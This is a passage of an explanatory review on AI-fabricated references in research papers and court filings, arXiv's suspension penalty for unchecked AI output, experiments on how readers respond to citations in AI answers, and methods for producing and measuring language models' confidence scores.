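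In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers came from three preprint servers, which post papers before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The rest were a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, a library of biomedical research.

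Software looked up each title in two scholarly databases and matched 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that were probably not academic works and cleaned up badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A final search of Google Scholar found some of those.

An unmatched reference may still be real, because databases have gaps and software misreads titles. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't classify individual references. They treat the unmatched share from before language models came into wide use as ordinary error and attribute the later rise to AI. In simplified form:

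fabricated references ≈ references × (unmatched share now − unmatched share before)

The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. For arXiv, that is 3,353 fabricated references out of roughly 860,000 in one month. The estimate for all four collections in 2025 is 146,932 fabricated references, which assumes that the trend continued from August, when the data end, through December.

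The method also assumes that ordinary errors didn't become more common, but they may have. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, point out that authors sometimes use a chatbot to format a reference list without noticing that it has reworded the titles. If a title changes enough, the real paper goes unmatched and adds to the estimate. Many of the apparent fabrications in Naser's test of ten models were garbled references of this kind.

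The audit can also undercount invented papers. It accepts a title if several papers cite it consistently, even when nobody can find the work itself, so an invented paper can pass if several authors have copied the citation. Zhao and colleagues consider their total a lower bound. That is plausible, but it is hard to be sure without knowing how many real titles chatbots have mangled.

The evidence linking fabricated references to AI is stronger than the evidence for their exact total. The timing supports the link, and fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had higher rates of fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44). The same relationship held for individual papers.

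Few of the affected papers have mostly invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This makes spot checks ineffective. If one reference in a list of 50 is fake, an editor who looks up five at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

### Why another audit found far fewer

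Topaz and colleagues, who tested 26 models on missing biomedical references, also audited published papers for *The Lancet* and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The Next Web reports that only one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023. The rate had climbed to one in 458 by 2025, and in early 2026 it reached one in 277.

Zhao and colleagues' estimate for 2025 alone is 36 times the Lancet total for about three years. The choice of papers explains little of this gap. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central alone had 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025, twice the entire Lancet total. The audits were also similar in size. The Next Web gives 126 million references for the Lancet audit, and Mind Matters' *Bogus AI-gen citations are multiplying rapidly in research* quotes a figure of 97 million from Nature.

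More likely, the totals measure different things. The Lancet total includes only particular references in particular papers and leaves out any that might be real, so it misses fabrications that nobody can confirm. Zhao and colleagues include the doubtful references and subtract the number of false alarms they expect, so their total also reflects anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022.

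A smaller investigation helps to decide between them. Naddaf and Quill report that Nature's news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, examined more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. The software ranked the publications by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. Of these, 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist.

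That is about 1 in 62, or seven times the Lancet rate for 2025, although the journalists checked only the 100 most suspicious publications. The sample covered all subjects, so the comparison with biomedicine is only rough. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection, so at least 1 paper in 50 had one. The journalists' hand-checked figure is much closer to Zhao and colleagues' than to the Lancet's, so the Lancet count is probably a minimum.

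### What moderators and reviewers catch

arXiv's moderators decide which papers the server will post, but they don't systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found that fabricated references were 4.5 times as common in them as in accepted ones. Moderation removes some fabrications because they tend to come with other faults. By the researchers' estimate, 78.8% still get through.

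Peer review doesn't seem to do much better. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because some of the unmatched references may have been real works missing from the databases, which nobody had a reason to remove.

Editors find many more fake references when they look for them. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to flag references that match published bibliographies only partly or in unusual ways, then checks the suspicious ones herself.

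Without such checks, finding a false reference can depend on luck. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned from a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited Cabanac's work on fabricated papers. The reference's title resembled that of a real preprint, but the journal name was wrong and the identifier didn't lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said the team had used ChatGPT to help find references and had verified them all, but this corrupted one had slipped in during drafting. The journal corrected it. The alert worked because the reference named a real researcher. No one gets an alert when the named authors are invented, and Zhao and colleagues found that authors named in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely than usual to match any real publication profile.

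### arXiv's one-year suspension

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Tay notes that he announced it in a thread on X rather than on a formal arXiv page. According to 404 Media, the penalty applies when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a language model wrote. Dietterich's examples were hallucinated references, a chatbot's leftover comments to the user, and a table with a note to fill in the real numbers.

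The authors cannot post on arXiv for one year, and after that arXiv will post their work only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted it. The second condition may be milder in practice. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can request reinstatement, that arXiv asks for peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases", and that the restriction typically ends after three such submissions.

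The Next Web reports that a moderator has to find the evidence, a section chair has to confirm it, and authors can appeal. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. It makes an exception for collaborations with thousands of members, such as those in particle physics, where one person may post a paper without clearance. arXiv would leave the main sanction to the collaboration, but would watch that person's later submissions closely and might suspend the person too.

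Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the rule at scale. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Richardson argues that thousands of manuscripts a year would qualify and that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If arXiv pursues only a few, authors may decide the risk is too small to worry about.

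This work is hard to automate. Of the 100 publications that Grounded AI ranked as most suspicious, 22 turned out to cite genuine works, and the journalists couldn't reach a conclusion about another 13. A server that suspended authors based on the software's ranking alone would have punished at least 22 groups of authors for citing real publications. Requiring incontrovertible evidence protects those authors, but it also means that each suspension takes a lot of work.

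Still, selective enforcement could deter some authors. Suppose 5,000 manuscripts a year qualified for the penalty and arXiv acted on 100. The risk would be only 2% per manuscript, but losing a year on arXiv is a serious penalty in fields where most people read papers there first. Looking up 50 references, by comparison, takes an hour or two. The penalty would probably have the least effect on people who submit under many names or don't expect to stay in research.

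Natalie Khalil, who runs an AI peer-review company, raised a different objection in a Nature news report, that banned researchers will post their work elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this doesn't justify letting them post it on arXiv.

There seems to be no public count of suspensions. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), relaying a report in Nature, states that arXiv banned a group of authors in May, but it gives no number and may only be describing the announcement. Submissions have kept rising. According to Gault (2026), arXiv received 40,363 in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and on October 1 it limited each author to two submissions a month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) puts the October total at 42,000.

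Those totals don't show whether the penalty works, because authors could be submitting more papers and checking them better. A better test would be to compare the share of unmatched references before and after May 2026, but Zhao and colleagues' data end nine months too early.

### Fake cases in court filings

The opposing side in a court case gains from finding a bad citation, and few scientific papers have a reader with that incentive. American lawyers also vouch for their filings by signing them. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a signature certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it.

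The first well-known failure of the AI era was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts how a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" so no new rule was necessary.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Robert (2026) reported 2,334 on November 23, 2026, in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. According to Vaquill (2026), about two-thirds of the cases were American in October. Hicks notes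 that most involve people representing themselves.

The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and considers the total modest.

However, some of the fall may disappear as more decisions are found. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database listed only 690 in mid-December 2025. Even five new cases a day for the rest of that month would account for only about 75 of the 254 extra cases. Charlotin probably added most of the others months later, and the count for the third quarter of 2026 is likely to grow in the same way.

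### A correction that removed only the quotation marks

One recent sanction shows why looking up a citation isn't enough. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided on November 13, 2026. A lawyer learned that quotations in a filing did not exist and submitted a correction that deleted the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place.

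The cited cases were all real, so checking only that they existed would not have caught the problem. The missing step was to open the decisions and compare them with the argument. This happened even though the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and the lawyer chaired its AI subcommittee. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally and did not sanction the firm.

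Other courts have gone further. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge removed a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case over fictitious citations in three filings, and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* reports that two lawyers who repeatedly cited invented cases lost the right to practise in a major US appeals court for six months.

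Some courts now explicitly require citations to be checked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2026 change to one US state's court rules, No. SC2026-0673, under which filers must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Checking that the authorities exist would catch the invented cases in *Mata*. Whether the rule would also catch a filing like the one in *Leiske* depends on how judges read "accurately cited". If it covers only names, dates and page numbers, a lawyer could comply and still misdescribe a decision. A rule requiring lawyers to confirm that each decision supports the argument would prohibit this, but it would take much longer to follow.

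### Cases where nobody established AI use

People invented and garbled citations before language models existed, so a fake case isn't proof that a chatbot wrote it. In *State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on December 4, 2026, a lawyer's brief cited two cases that did not exist. The lawyer admitted not checking enough and could not explain where the cases came from, but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court did not decide how the citations arose, but it struck them and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel.

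An AI incident tracker run by the company Axis Intelligence listed the case anyway. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) found that the entry recorded the lawyer's denial correctly but named generative AI as the system involved, although the tracker's published rules exclude judgments that don't establish where a false citation came from. The entry is a small example of a citation that exists but doesn't support the claim.

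Other collections are more open about such cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which Charlotin calls a judgment call. Lee (2026), an English barrister, mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, and warns that inclusion does not establish that anyone used AI. By Lee's provisional count, 64% of the 100 entries involve people without a lawyer and 18% involve lawyers or their firms.

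Sometimes the evidence of AI use comes from outside the judgment. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about an English prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent. Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory. The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI answer that appeared during a web search.

This uncertainty makes it harder to count the errors AI causes, but it matters much less for enforcing the rule. The Nebraska court could act without knowing where the fake cases came from, because lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. Placing the duty on whoever signs the document avoids a dispute about authorship that a court often can't resolve.

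### Undetected errors and the missing comparison

Charlotin's 2,334 cases can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people drafted with AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes an attempt to estimate this from complaints in four US state courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the share of examined complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. But one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

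The database also includes only filings in which somebody noticed the problem and a judge wrote about it, so it may miss a fake case cited in an undefended lawsuit. Misused real sources are even harder to count because a title search cannot find them, though Zhao and colleagues consider them more common than invented references.

Invented references can become harder to detect over time. Google Scholar creates entries for works that other papers cite, whether or not anyone can find the works, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries for publications that don't exist. An author who checks such a reference will find it listed.

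The records also don't show what would have happened without a citation requirement. There would probably be fewer fake references, since asking models for citations made them invent more in Naboulsi's tests. But readers would lose the means of catching many false claims. In *Mata*, the false statements about the law came with case names that anyone could look up. Without the names, the other side would have had to search for decisions that might support the statements and prove that none existed.

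A fairer test would compare similar preprint servers, or similar courts, that have different rules. Researchers could run Zhao and colleagues' audit on arXiv and on a server without the suspension penalty, before and after May 2026. For courts, they could draw random samples of filings from states with and without a verification rule and look up every case cited. Random samples would also avoid the database's main weakness, because they would include filings that nobody had challenged.

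## Experiments on how people respond to citations

A citation exposes a false claim only if somebody opens the source. In court, the opposing lawyer has a reason to check. Most people who read an AI answer have little time and no opponent who would check it for them, so they may take the presence of a citation as proof.

Experiments on this question measure different outcomes that are easy to confuse: stated trust (how people rate an answer), agreement (whether they adopt it), and final accuracy (whether the answer they settle on is correct). The goal is appropriate reliance, or accepting the system's claim when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Trust ratings alone can't show whether people do this.

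### Trust in answers with citations

The largest experiment is Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), with 4,927 US adults. Participants read Google's AI answers to nine questions, mostly on public affairs, and rated each answer on a 7-point scale for qualities such as accuracy and believability. One group saw clickable references and another saw the same text without them. The references raised average trust by 0.091 points, a statistically significant but small increase.

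For seven of the questions, Li and Aral also prepared a version with one reference replaced by a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. Trust was only 0.021 points lower with the bad link, a difference that could be due to chance. They conclude that even invalid references raise trust, but they replaced only one reference per answer, so the result mainly shows that people overlook a single bad link. The test of irrelevant pages, which matters more for technical claims because the link still works, covered only two questions. Its margin of error was about 0.13 points either way, larger than the effect of adding references.

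A more worrying example is one of Google's original answers, about how governments fight inflation. It included higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. References significantly raised trust in this answer too.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions each and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Some participants were shown random citations, which were pages the software had found for other people's questions. In the paper's statistical model, having citations raised the rating by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, so answers with random citations were still rated about 0.13 points higher than answers with none.

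Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but a 0.13-point increase is weak evidence. Their published code treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so the true uncertainty is larger than they report. The 0.27-point penalty for random citations is also hard to explain. Participants saw only a number such as "[1]" unless they hovered over it to reveal the address, which they did for 9.8% of the answers with citations. For those answers to account for the whole penalty, their ratings would have to be almost three points lower, yet answers with random citations that participants had checked still averaged 7.55. Some of the penalty probably came from differences between the people in each group.

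People also seem to favour citations when they choose between answers. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes from people who asked a question and compared two anonymous AI answers. Answers with more citations tended to win. In a sample of about 800 conversations, the link between citations and winning was nearly as strong for irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.273) as for supporting ones (0.285). These are correlations, so answers with many citations may have won for other reasons, but the votes give little sign that people checked whether the sources supported the claims.

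### Clicks in ordinary use

Browsing data suggest that people rarely open the sources in AI search summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports on 900 US adults who let an app record their browsing in March 2025. About 18% of their 68,879 Google searches produced an AI summary, and they clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits to those results pages.

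The true figure may be somewhat higher. Pew repeated the searches in April to find out which pages each summary cited, and by then Google may have changed the links. Pew also counted only the first three sources. Even if it missed most of the clicks, people would still have opened a source in only a few percent of visits.

People also clicked on ordinary search results less often when a summary appeared, in 8% of visits compared with 15% without one. Summaries appear more often for long queries and questions, which could explain part of the difference. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) still found fewer clicks after accounting for these query features and individual habits, but they note that browsing records can't prove that the summaries caused the drop. Search Engine Land reports that, in SparkToro's data for January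 to April 2026, click-through rates fell by nearly 60% when AI Overviews appeared, though that figure doesn't show how often people clicked on the cited sources.

Readers on a newspaper's own website behaved differently. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 37,561 readers who searched *The Washington Post*'s archive in October and November 2024. Some saw only the usual results, and others also saw an AI answer that cited up to five articles. In the group with AI answers, clicks on cited articles were 14 percentage points more common and clicks on the usual results were 21 points less common.

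The *Post*'s readers had come to a news site, where the cited article was often what they wanted to read, whereas someone who asks Google for a film's release date may want only the date. Lee and colleagues also note that readers may click for more detail as well as to verify a claim. The 14-point figure therefore shows that people will open cited pages in some settings, but not that they check claims there.

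### Agreement and final accuracy

Researchers need to know when the AI is wrong to test whether sources improve decisions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The questions had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer ended up with the right one.

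| What accompanied the answer | Final answer correct when AI was right | Final answer correct when AI was wrong | Confidence when AI was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. But sources also made people more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong, even though most of those answers were wrong. A company that measured only confidence would have seen little difference between explanations and sources.

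The best combination depends on how often the AI is right. If people responded the same way to a more accurate system, sources alone would give the best results until the AI was right about 57% of the time, and sources with an explanation would do better above that. If the AI were right 90% of the time, adding sources to explained answers would raise people's accuracy only from about 72% to 74%, while a person who accepted every answer would score 90%. People might well trust a better system more, and Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Still, the calculation shows that rejecting right answers can lower accuracy more than accepting wrong ones.

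Participants opened at least one source for 26% of the answers that included sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but opened none. Kim and colleagues didn't assign people to open sources, so those who did may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with. The 24.2% was also slightly higher than the 19.5% for people without sources, though that difference could be due to chance.

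These results fit with the studies of trust. A link can reassure everyone who sees it, including readers who never open the page and so can't be corrected by it. If opening a source caused the entire 13-point difference, opening sources for a quarter of the answers, as people did in this experiment, would produce an average gain of about 3 points across all wrong answers. At the 1% rate in Pew's data, the gain would be about 0.1 points.

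Of the people who opened a source when Theta was wrong, 63% still gave the wrong answer, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Fake or misleading sources would presumably have helped even less. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A reader who opened a page on Brazil's population would still have had to find the continent's total and compare the two.

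In that case, readers could also have spotted the mistake without a source. Theta answered yes, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People gave the correct answer 30.3% of the time after reading a self-contradictory explanation, compared with 16.7% after a consistent one. The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

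### Showing the evidence beside the claim

A system can reduce the work of checking by showing the relevant passage next to the claim, so the reader doesn't have to open a page and search it. Few research systems are that precise. Of the studies surveyed by Schreieder and colleagues, 43% used citations to whole documents, 40% to paragraphs and 12% to sentences.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), participants judged whether details that an AI had extracted from three articles on wildlife conservation were correct. About 30% of the details were wrong. For example, the AI might place a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. One group had the full article as a PDF, another had three paragraphs that software had selected from it, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

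People worked faster with the paragraphs than with the full article, and their overall accuracy was similar. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them accepted more of the AI's answers and caught fewer errors. The researchers had asked the model to justify each answer, so an explanation that weighed the evidence for and against might do less harm. The researchers suggest that the full article may allow more accurate judgements of complex answers, such as a list of recommended actions.

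The software chose paragraphs that shared words with the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong. This resembles the answer-first method of finding citations, but with a safeguard: the software searched only the correct article. A system that searched the whole web for text about Alberta might have found a different study that seemed to confirm the mistake.

Irons and colleagues also made checking the participants' only task and showed everyone some evidence. The experiment therefore shows which form of evidence works best once people look at it, but not whether people who would never click on a link would pay attention to a passage beside the claim. That seems likely, since reading a paragraph takes less effort than opening a page, but it needs a test in ordinary use.

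A quoted passage also has to be long enough to support the whole claim, and many of Claude Opus 5's quotations in the clinical test were not. A quotation that gives 276 megapascals but omits the heading stating the alloy's heat treatment could mislead an engineer more than a link alone would, because it makes the claim look as if it has already been checked.

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) lists other proposed aids, including warnings, displays of the model's reasoning and apologies. Tests of these aids often report better error detection, faster checking or more favourable ratings, but little research examines why and how people check AI answers in everyday life.

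### Experts checking technical claims

Most of these experiments tested members of the public on general questions. Citations may raise experts' trust less. In Li and Aral's experiment, references raised trust less among people with a college degree and among those who worked in technology, although neither group was judging claims in its own field.

People judging answers to scientific questions seem to pay more attention to citation quality than voters in Search Arena do. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, found a weaker preference than Search Arena did for answers with many citations, and a clear preference for relevant citations attached to the right claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging answers to research questions preferred a wider variety of citations but fewer in total, and penalised answers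 whose citations did not match their reference lists. Neither result shows that these people would catch a false claim.

Experts can also spot some errors without a source. An engineer would probably reject a yield strength of 2,760 megapascals for 6061-T6 at once, whereas most of Kim and colleagues' participants had no idea what the right answer should be. But the same knowledge could make a plausible error harder to catch, because a value for the wrong heat treatment may look reasonable enough that the engineer doesn't open the data sheet. Professionals also sometimes fail to check even when it is their duty, as the lawyers who filed invented cases did.

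In a direct test, researchers would give engineers a set of claims from data sheets, some with values for the wrong heat treatment. They would randomly assign each engineer a link, a page number or the full table row with its heading, and then count the wrong values accepted, the right values rejected and the minutes spent. The engineers should have a design to finish, because people who know their job is to find errors are likely to check more than they would at work. In Kim and colleagues' research, participants who had to think aloud in a preliminary study opened sources 64% of the time, more than twice the rate in the online experiment.

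## What a confidence number means and how it is tested

A displayed confidence of 90% helps an engineer only if they know what event the number refers to and someone has compared the system's earlier confidence numbers with how often its claims were right.

### What "90%" can refer to

Most readers would probably take a 90% confidence label to mean that the claim has a 90% chance of being true. About nine in ten claims with that label should then be right.

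But the number might be the probability that the cited source supports the claim. HallOumi, the judge model from the audits of Google's AI Overviews, produces such scores. If the cited data sheet has a misprint, a support score of 99% can be justified even though the value is false.

A system may also show how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. A model that learned the wrong yield strength in training could repeat it in every attempt and score 100%.

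The 90% may instead be only the probability of the next words. *Certainty robustness* (2026) points out that these probabilities reflect what sounds plausible given the training data, which can differ from verified fact. For example, "276" might be likely because it appears on many web pages, including some that give it as a typical value when the engineer needs a guaranteed minimum.

Some numbers labelled "confidence" are not the probability that an answer is right. *To Make, or to Buy* (Parikh, 2026) shows the output of Jev, a decision model, which picks from a fixed list of options and gives each one a probability. For a review of some curly fries, Jev gave 0.51 to "Happy", 0.49 to "Thrilled" and 0 to "Lukewarm", along with a "confidence" of 0.27. That figure roughly matches a formula that rescales the top probability so that a blind guess among three options scores 0 and certainty scores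 1: (0.51 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) ≈ 0.27. Reading it as a 27% chance of being right would understate the model's own estimate of 51% by almost half.

### How systems produce the numbers

Getting a confidence number from token probabilities takes the least extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. Twenty tokens at 98% each come to only 67%, so software often takes an average per token instead.

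A confidence score based on next-word probabilities depends on phrasing. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, note that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all answer the same question correctly, but each requires different predictions about the next word. A low score may mean only that the model could word the correct answer in several ways.

A developer can also ask the model to rate its own confidence. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives a prompt that includes the question and the model's full answer, and tells the model to give a score from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"). This works even when a company doesn't reveal its model's token probabilities. But the model generates the score in the same way as the rest of its text, so the wording of the prompt can change the score.

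Two hybrid methods ask about confidence but read the answer from token probabilities. In one, the developer asks the model whether its answer is true or false and takes the probability of the token for "true". The other appears in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026). The model starts to write a confidence such as "0.9", and software reads the probability *P*(*d*) of each of the ten digits *d* that could follow the decimal point:

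*c* = Σ *P*(*d*) × (*d*/10 + 0.05)

If the digit 9 has a probability of 80% and the digit 5 has 20%, the score is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.87. A display of the written figure would show only the 9.

Measuring agreement across samples takes more computing because the system has to answer the question several times. If eight of ten answers give 276 megapascals, the score is 80%. Software first has to group the answers that match, and it may count "276 MPa" and "40 ksi" as different answers even though they are the same strength in different units.

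"Self-consistency" can also refer to a different calculation. In the study of verbalised confidence, it is the average stated confidence of the answers in the largest matching group. Suppose three of four answers are 276 megapascals, with stated confidences of 95%, 90% and 85%, and the fourth is 240. The share of matching answers is 75%, but the study's score is 90%.

Agreement between separately trained models has the same weakness as repetition by one model. Rudner and Toner warn that several models can share a wrong answer, which creates a false impression of confidence.

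A separate model can check the claim, sometimes against the source, and return its own score. It may catch errors that the first model would repeat, but someone has to test its scores too. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) describes people who accept a decision model's default cut-off of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task.

No method is clearly best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three methods on 50 hard science questions, using the model gpt-4.1-mini. Agreement correlated with correctness at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the true-or-false method. Stated confidence did best on another measure, which tracks the errors that remain when a system answers only the questions it scores highest. With 50 questions, these differences could be due to chance. On a separate set of 50 competition mathematics problems, software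 could extract a stated confidence figure for only three.

### Measuring the numbers

Suppose a tester checks 200 claims from one system. Of the 100 claims marked 90%, 70 are right, and of the 100 marked 60%, 55 are right.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups claims with similar scores into bins. For each bin, the tester takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of claims:

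ECE = (100/200) × |0.90 − 0.70| + (100/200) × |0.60 − 0.55| = 0.100 + 0.025 = 0.125

The Brier score works claim by claim. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = [70 × (0.1)² + 30 × (0.9)² + 55 × (0.4)² + 45 × (0.6)²] / 200 = 50 / 200 = 0.25

Lower is better for both measures. The 30 wrong claims marked 90% account for nearly half the Brier total, because squaring penalises confident errors heavily. The display's Brier score of 0.25 is no better than that of a system that marked every claim 50%.

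Discrimination is how well the scores rank right claims above wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Here there are 125 × 75 = 9,375 such pairs. The right claim scores higher in 3,150 pairs and ties in 4,575, which gives an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

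If the system marked all 200 claims 62.5%, the label would be perfectly calibrated, because 125 of them are right, but it wouldn't show which claims are more likely to be right than others.

| Labels on the same 200 claims | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.58 |
| All 50% | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| All 62.5% | 0 | 0.234 | 0.50 |
| 70% and 55% | 0 | 0.229 | 0.58 |

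The uniform 62.5% label scores better than the original labels on both ECE and the Brier score, but it wouldn't help an engineer with time to check only half the claims decide which ones to check. With the original labels, checking the 60% group would expose 45 errors, compared with an average of 37.5 in a random 100 claims. The labels in the last row keep that advantage without overstating accuracy.

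ECE can also miss errors that cancel within a bin. Suppose claims marked 81% are right 89% of the time, and an equal number marked 89% are right 81% of the time. A bin covering 80% to 90% would show no error. The Brier score avoids this problem because it needs no bins.

The result also depends on sample size. If 55 of 100 claims labelled 60% are right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 65%, so the label may be accurate. If 70 of 100 claims labelled 90% are right, that is far too few for the label to be accurate.

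### Measured overconfidence

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, September 2026) reports a much larger gap between confidence and accuracy. It studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI model picks it from 24 similar-looking ones. GPT-4.1's confidence averaged 97.3% over 554 placements, but 53.4% of them were right.

The 97.3% was the probability of the token that named the chosen piece, not a confidence level given in the model's answer. When the researchers separately prompted the model to divide 100% confidence among the pieces, the chosen piece received an average of 54.7%. They also tested a corrected version of the token probabilities.

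| Score for the same placements | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 97.3% | 0.442 | 0.439 | 0.644 |
| Corrected token probability | 53.1% | 0.157 | 0.271 | 0.623 |
| Stated belief | 54.7% | 0.152 | 0.253 | 0.648 |

On average, the stated belief was only about one point above the true rate. But its ECE was 0.152, so many individual figures were too high or too low, and these errors largely cancelled out in the average. Assigning 53.4% confidence to every placement would have given a Brier score of 0.249, slightly better than any score in the table. The stated belief still ranked right placements above wrong ones more often than chance.

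The 44-point gap is a poor estimate for technical claims by current systems, because the test was a visual puzzle and GPT-4.1 is an old model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models by asking for an answer and a probability on 200 multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, calculation, exact words from books, and facts a model should have no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid.

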